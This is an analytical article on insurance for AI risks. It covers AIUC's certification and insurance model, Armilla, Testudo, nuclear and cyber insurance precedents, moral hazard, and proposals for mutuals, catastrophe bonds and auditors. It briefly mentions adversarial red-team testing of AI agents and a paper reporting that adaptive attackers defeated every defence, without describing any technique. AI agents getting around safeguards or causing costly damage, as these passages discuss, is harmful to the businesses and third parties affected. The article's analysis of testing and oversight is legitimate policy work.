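AIUC revised the standard in July 2026 for coding agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they change the systems they work on. Neely summarizes the company's premise as the idea that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. No policy that explicitly covers AI is known to pay close to that much.

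### From test results to a premium

Insurance Journal reported in July 2025 that AIUC ties the cost and availability of cover to audit results, with safer systems getting better terms. Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers already know what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can put the results of adversarial tests, which try to make an agent fail, directly into their pricing models.

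In principle this makes up for the missing claims history, but the tests measure only what share of attacks succeed, and an insurer also needs to know how many attacks there will be. Suppose a company faces 400 attacks of one kind a year, each costing $5,000 if it succeeds. If safeguards cut the success rate from 25% to 2.5%, the expected annual loss drops from $500,000 to $50,000. If the company actually faces 4,000 attacks, both expected losses are ten times as large, and the tests would not reveal this. So the tests are good evidence that one agent is safer than another, but much weaker evidence of what premium to charge for either.

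The 90% improvement may also be overstated. Labenz brought up a paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers who adapted to each defence got past all of them. Kvist agreed that there is no clear answer to when testing should stop. AIUC keeps adding new attacks to its quarterly tests, which helps, but criminals can try new attacks between tests.

The best-known policy so far belongs to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and supplies the technology for more than three million voice agents. In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with insurance for voice agents backed by AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement mentions cover for an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, but doesn't specify a limit, premium or exclusions. It is also unclear how far the cover extends to agents that ElevenLabs'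 customers build. Those customers can apply for their own certificates, and one got its certificate in four weeks.

### Who pays AIUC's claims?

Insurers, rather than AIUC, pay the claims on its policies. Dattani said in 2025 that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay AIUC according to how profitable the policies turn out to be.

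The names of these insurers are not public. Dattani called them some of the most established in the world, and Kvist, in the ElevenLabs announcement, called them "leading insurers". People from QBE and Generali contributed to AIUC's study of large losses, but that does not show that either company backs AIUC's policies. AIUC also has not published any claims on its policies.

The secrecy matters because the certification process may involve conflicts of interest, an objection that Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The vendor chooses its own auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies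 they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC replies that the rating agencies lost nothing directly when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC has money at stake. If certified agents cause large losses, it earns little or nothing from the insurance. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, but only where it has sold insurance along with the certificate. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but only some to need insurance. When an agent has a certificate but no policy, AIUC keeps its fee whatever happens and risks only its reputation, which the rating agencies also risked.

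The reply is also weakest for rare disasters. A managing general agent can lose its future income, but the insurers pay the claims. If a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of surfacing each year, AIUC would probably collect good commissions for decades before anyone discovered that its tests had missed it. The insurers have a much stronger reason to check the tests and may well do so, but outsiders can't tell while the insurers remain anonymous.

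Some of AIUC's statements support its critics. In July 2026 AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and said that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few testing companies could produce "correlated false confidence". That warning would apply to AIUC if its standard succeeds, because thousands of agents would have passed the same tests and could share any weaknesses the tests miss.

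AIUC could answer much of this by naming its insurers and publishing the losses of certified agents. Until then, a buyer should treat the certificate as evidence that someone tested a particular agent, and ask which version was tested. Zeltser gives similar advice.

### Armilla and Testudo

Two startups sell AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters. Armilla, based in Toronto, is a coverholder, meaning that Lloyd's syndicates have authorised it to issue policies for them. It launched its policy in April 2025 with Chaucer among the underwriters. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) also lists Axis Capital, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as backers.

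Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* lists cover for customers' financial losses from wrong outputs, for defamation, and for agents that make bad decisions or fail to pass a problem to a human. This is closer to ordinary liability insurance than aiSure's performance cover, because it covers claims by other people. Armilla assesses an applicant's AI system before offering a policy.

Testudo insures companies against lawsuits arising from generative AI. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour based on general facts about the customer's business, its uses of AI and its model supplier. Testudo also scans American court records to see where claims are coming from. An hour is too short to test a customer's system, so two customers with the same model and very different safeguards might pay similar premiums. But because Testudo asks every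 customer for its model supplier, it can easily track how many of its policies one faulty model could affect.

| Policy | Highest published limit | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|
| aiSure, sold by Munich Re | Not public | Munich Re and its subsidiaries |
| Mosaic with aiSure | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) | Mosaic, probably with Munich Re |
| AIUC | Not public | Unnamed insurers |
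| Armilla | $25 million or more per organisation | Lloyd's underwriters and other backers |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Lloyd's underwriters, reportedly with Atrium and QBE |

The Testudo figures are less certain than the others because they come from an anonymous website, agentinsured-eu.pages.dev. The same site's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* reports that Armilla refuses to insure medical diagnostics and mental health applications. If that is right, Armilla excludes some of the uses in which a wrong answer could do a person the most harm.

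In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer began selling AI cover together with cyber and technology E&O cover, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The cyber side has a $10 million limit, separate from the AI limit, and the contract sets out how the two policies respond when a loss involves both. If a customer's chatbot leaks data, this should shorten the usual dispute between insurers over which policy pays. Neither Armilla nor Testudo seems to have published a claim that would show how its policy wording works in practice.

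## Can insurers make AI developers act more safely?

Insurers could probably push AI developers to prevent losses that the insurers can measure and afford to pay. The argument is much weaker for the largest catastrophes. In both cases, governments would probably have to make developers buy enough cover.

AIUC's founders argued in a July 2025 essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, that insurers can make AI developers act more safely. They reasoned that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work. It can then require customers to follow a standard and let auditors check that they do. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares this to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where insurance rewarded safer building practices. All three have worked for AIUC, which would gain customers if developers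 or governments accepted the argument.

The argument that insurers can make AI developers act more safely assumes that developers are liable for the harm they cause, because otherwise they would have no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), make this point in disputing a state report's suggestion that insurance could work on its own.

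### Electricity, cars and nuclear power

In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark is now on billions of products. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out that manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil, a law professor who also contributed to AIUC's study of large losses, thinks this still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who buy it. An AI model that breaks into a stranger's computers harms someone who never chose it, so customers would put less pressure on its developer to get honest tests.

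American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for safety. A carmaker earns little from headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers, but an insurer that covers those drivers saves on claims. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites research linking the institute's headlight ratings to crash rates at night. But car insurers have many crashes to learn from, and Trout acknowledges that insurers rarely cooperate this well.

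Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an AI catastrophe, and private insurance would supply only about 3% of the maximum compensation fund for an American nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 covered reactors must afterward contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5% surcharge on those contributions can bring the whole fund to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

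Congress would decide what to do about damage above that limit, and the Act specifies no source of money for it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster reportedly caused over $90 billion of damage to the public.

The biggest claim so far came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That money was for claims by the public, not for decontaminating the plant, so the regulator's account doesn't support the statement by AIUC's founders that insurance fully covered the cleanup. After the accident, the regulator began to require separate insurance for decontamination, now at least $1.06 billion per site, because it feared that operators could not pay for it.

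Nuclear insurers seem to inspect carefully. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and charges more for plants that do badly in its inspections. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. This is good evidence that insurers can price a risk even when there have been few accidents. But premiums also include expenses and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have predicted the risk less accurately than the 1981 study implies. Federal regulators also supervised the plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much the insurers improved safety.

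### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Trout's December 2025 framework, insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Those efforts include inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing some, and paying for safety research. Trout works for AIUC, but the company did not fund the research.

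Insurance can improve matters only if the developer's incentives are already flawed. The textbook example is what lawyers call a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $50 million a year (0.05% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $5 million a year, and it will not spend $30 million for that.

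Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $100 billion. If the insurer charges exactly its expected loss, the premium is $100 million a year, or $50 million with the precaution. Spending $30 million on the precaution would then save the developer $50 million a year in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is $100 million either way, and the developer no longer gains even the $5 million, because the insurer would pay for everything. Compulsory insurance would then make the developer less careful.

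The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer with only $20 billion can also ignore most of the harm. The precaution reduces its expected loss by $10 million a year, so competition would not push the discount above that. The discount and the $5 million that the developer saves by protecting its own assets would total at most $15 million, less than the $30 million that the precaution costs.

Trout does not think this is the main problem with frontier developers. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, an amount Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay themselves. He thinks smaller developers might go bankrupt, with Anthropic a possible exception. He put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. By June 2026 its annualized revenue was $47 billion, which makes his conclusion more convincing.

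He blames other distortions more. Developers are racing for market share, and research into rare disasters does little to win customers. Competitors can copy that research, so they get much of the benefit. An AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island would hurt the whole industry, but each developer considers only its own share of the damage. Founders may also be overconfident.

Developers already have a reason to prevent ordinary product failures, because customers leave if a chatbot keeps getting things wrong. Trout therefore thinks insurers can do the most to improve safety where a catastrophe would harm third parties. Evidence from pollution insurance is consistent with this. Studies of leaking underground storage tanks found that insurance reduced harm, while a study of routine pollution in China found that insurance made companies less careful.

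### The warning from cyber insurance

Governments once hoped that cyber insurers would do what AIUC now promises. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. The idea was that insurers would work out which defences stopped attacks and give discounts to companies that used them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this never happened. Most cyber insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. They send long questionnaires about security but rarely inspect the systems themselves. A company can report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forget to turn it on for some old accounts.

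Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult. Data on past losses is scarce and quickly goes out of date, and experts don't agree on how to secure a model. Insurers who want to grow quickly will be tempted to skip expensive inspections. Premiums based on a company's size might keep insurers solvent, but the developer in the example would pay the same with or without the precaution.

A liability insurer can also reduce its claims without reducing harm. It pays only when its customer is liable, so it may gain as much from a lawyer who keeps an incident report out of court as from an engineer who prevents the incident. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports for this reason. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He recommends strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was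 careful, because that leaves less for lawyers to dispute.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can require a precaution like this without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Trout adds that even crude premiums make it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which might slow a developer down without making its models safer.

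His best reply is that most cyber policies have low limits, so inspecting each customer thoroughly would cost too much. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. An insurer with billions at stake on each of five developers could afford to send engineers to inspect them, as the nuclear insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that selling small AI policies to thousands of businesses would make them safer, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few very large policies would work.

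Trout's defence of cyber insurers' pricing is less convincing. He points out that their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. But most of the insured losses from NotPetya fell on property policies, so the cyber figures are weak evidence of whether anyone had priced such an attack. He also attributes the high losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

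### Underpricing and losses too big to pay

Insurers entering a new market may deliberately charge too little to win customers and collect data before their rivals do. The underwriter who set the price may have changed jobs long before a rare disaster happens.

Terrorism shows how badly insurers can misjudge a risk. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have recognised, even when data are scarce, and very badly with dangers they have not thought of. AI could pose either kind of danger, because insurers know that a widely used model could fail, but the failure that causes ruinous losses may be one that nobody has described.

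Weil answers that insurers only need a price they are willing to accept, not the exact probability. They can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which gives the developer a reason to let them inspect it. This answer is reasonable for losses that insurers can pay.

Weil concedes that in an extreme catastrophe the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt too. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. But he argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme losses. That seems right for security and containment, which failed in a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. It is less convincing for precautions such as checking a chatbot's answers against the company's refund policy, which prevents everyday claims but won't stop anyone from using a model to design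 a virus.

Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover. Courts would award them after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that almost happened, so the developer would pay while it still had money. But courts would have to decide how close the catastrophe came and how bad it would have been, which would be difficult.

### A mutual, catastrophe bonds or a government backstop

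Trout wants to make insurance compulsory for a few frontier developers. It would cover only named catastrophes, but each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more. Insurers could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. He thinks a broad requirement for $100 million policies would mostly cover small losses and change little.

He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single firm they insure. A developer that used one would be paying premiums to itself, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to check its work.

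Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects none of them to offer much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to set up a mutual, an insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government could force insurers to form a pool, like the one for nuclear power. Members of a mutual would share each other's losses, so they would have a reason to watch each other. They could also lend the mutual engineers who understand the models.

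Weil relies on competition between insurers to set the right premiums. Trout prefers a single insurer, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Trout's reasoning is stronger when there are only a few developers to insure. But the members of a mutual might also agree to set lenient safety rules for themselves. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, which should discourage it from charging too little, but it's less clear that a rating agency would notice weak safety rules.

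The $2 billion limit is also small compared with the harm. In the example, if the insurer charged its expected loss, the insurance would raise the value of the precaution to the developer by only $1 million a year. But if the premium were 6% to 10% of the limit, or $120 million to $200 million, a discount of a quarter would pay for the precaution. So the insurer would have to offer large discounts for evidence of safety, or refuse to cover a developer that did not take the precaution.

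For larger losses, Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, among other remedies. Investors put up money and earn interest on it, but if a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the losses instead of back to them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used these bonds for earthquake insurance. They bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, and the money is already there when the disaster happens. But both sides can check an earthquake's magnitude, and there is no obvious equivalent for an AI catastrophe. Investors would also be unlikely to inspect a developer's safeguards themselves.

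Weil suggests that developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as nuclear operators do. There are far fewer developers than reactors, so each would have to pay a larger share. If six companies had to raise $15 billion, each would pay $2.5 billion. The richest could afford that, and it would give them a strong interest in their rivals' safety. To raise $100 billion, each would have to pay nearly $17 billion.

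Only governments could pay for losses beyond that. After the 2001 attacks, the United States agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, capping total payouts at $100 billion a year. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes phasing in a federal backstop for AI, modelled on the nuclear scheme.

A backstop would compensate victims, but a free one would do little for safety. If the government paid for everything above the developer's $10 billion, the precaution would still be worth only $5 million to the developer. Trout (2024) considers how the government could act as insurer of last resort for AI risks that private insurers can't cover. He would have the government charge premiums that reflect the risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous development. But governments have found it hard to charge such premiums. Trout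 notes that the federal flood programme has struggled to set its prices, and that the terrorism programme charges a flat rate, and only after an attack. He cites evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other countries did.

### Insurers or auditors?

American lawmakers have so far shown more interest in auditors than in compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court.

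Weil objects, as Zeltser did about AIUC's certificates, that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need the expertise to spot them, and private auditors were to be used because the government lacked that expertise.

The same objection applies to the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their own outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

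Under compulsory insurance, an insurer could employ the same auditors and would lose money if they were wrong. This is an advantage for losses that the insurer can pay and bears itself. AIUC has less at stake because it passes claims on to other insurers. Auditors, however, can start now, before anyone has agreed on a price for insurance, and can look for dangers that no policy covers. For the most extreme risks, Weil wants public oversight as well as insurance, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with regulation, including compulsory audits, tests and reports of AI harms.

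No law yet appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. In July 2026, Weil was still proposing such a requirement as an amendment to the FRONTIER Act. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes large developers report their risks and safeguards but does not focus on liability for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 11 minutes in June 2026.
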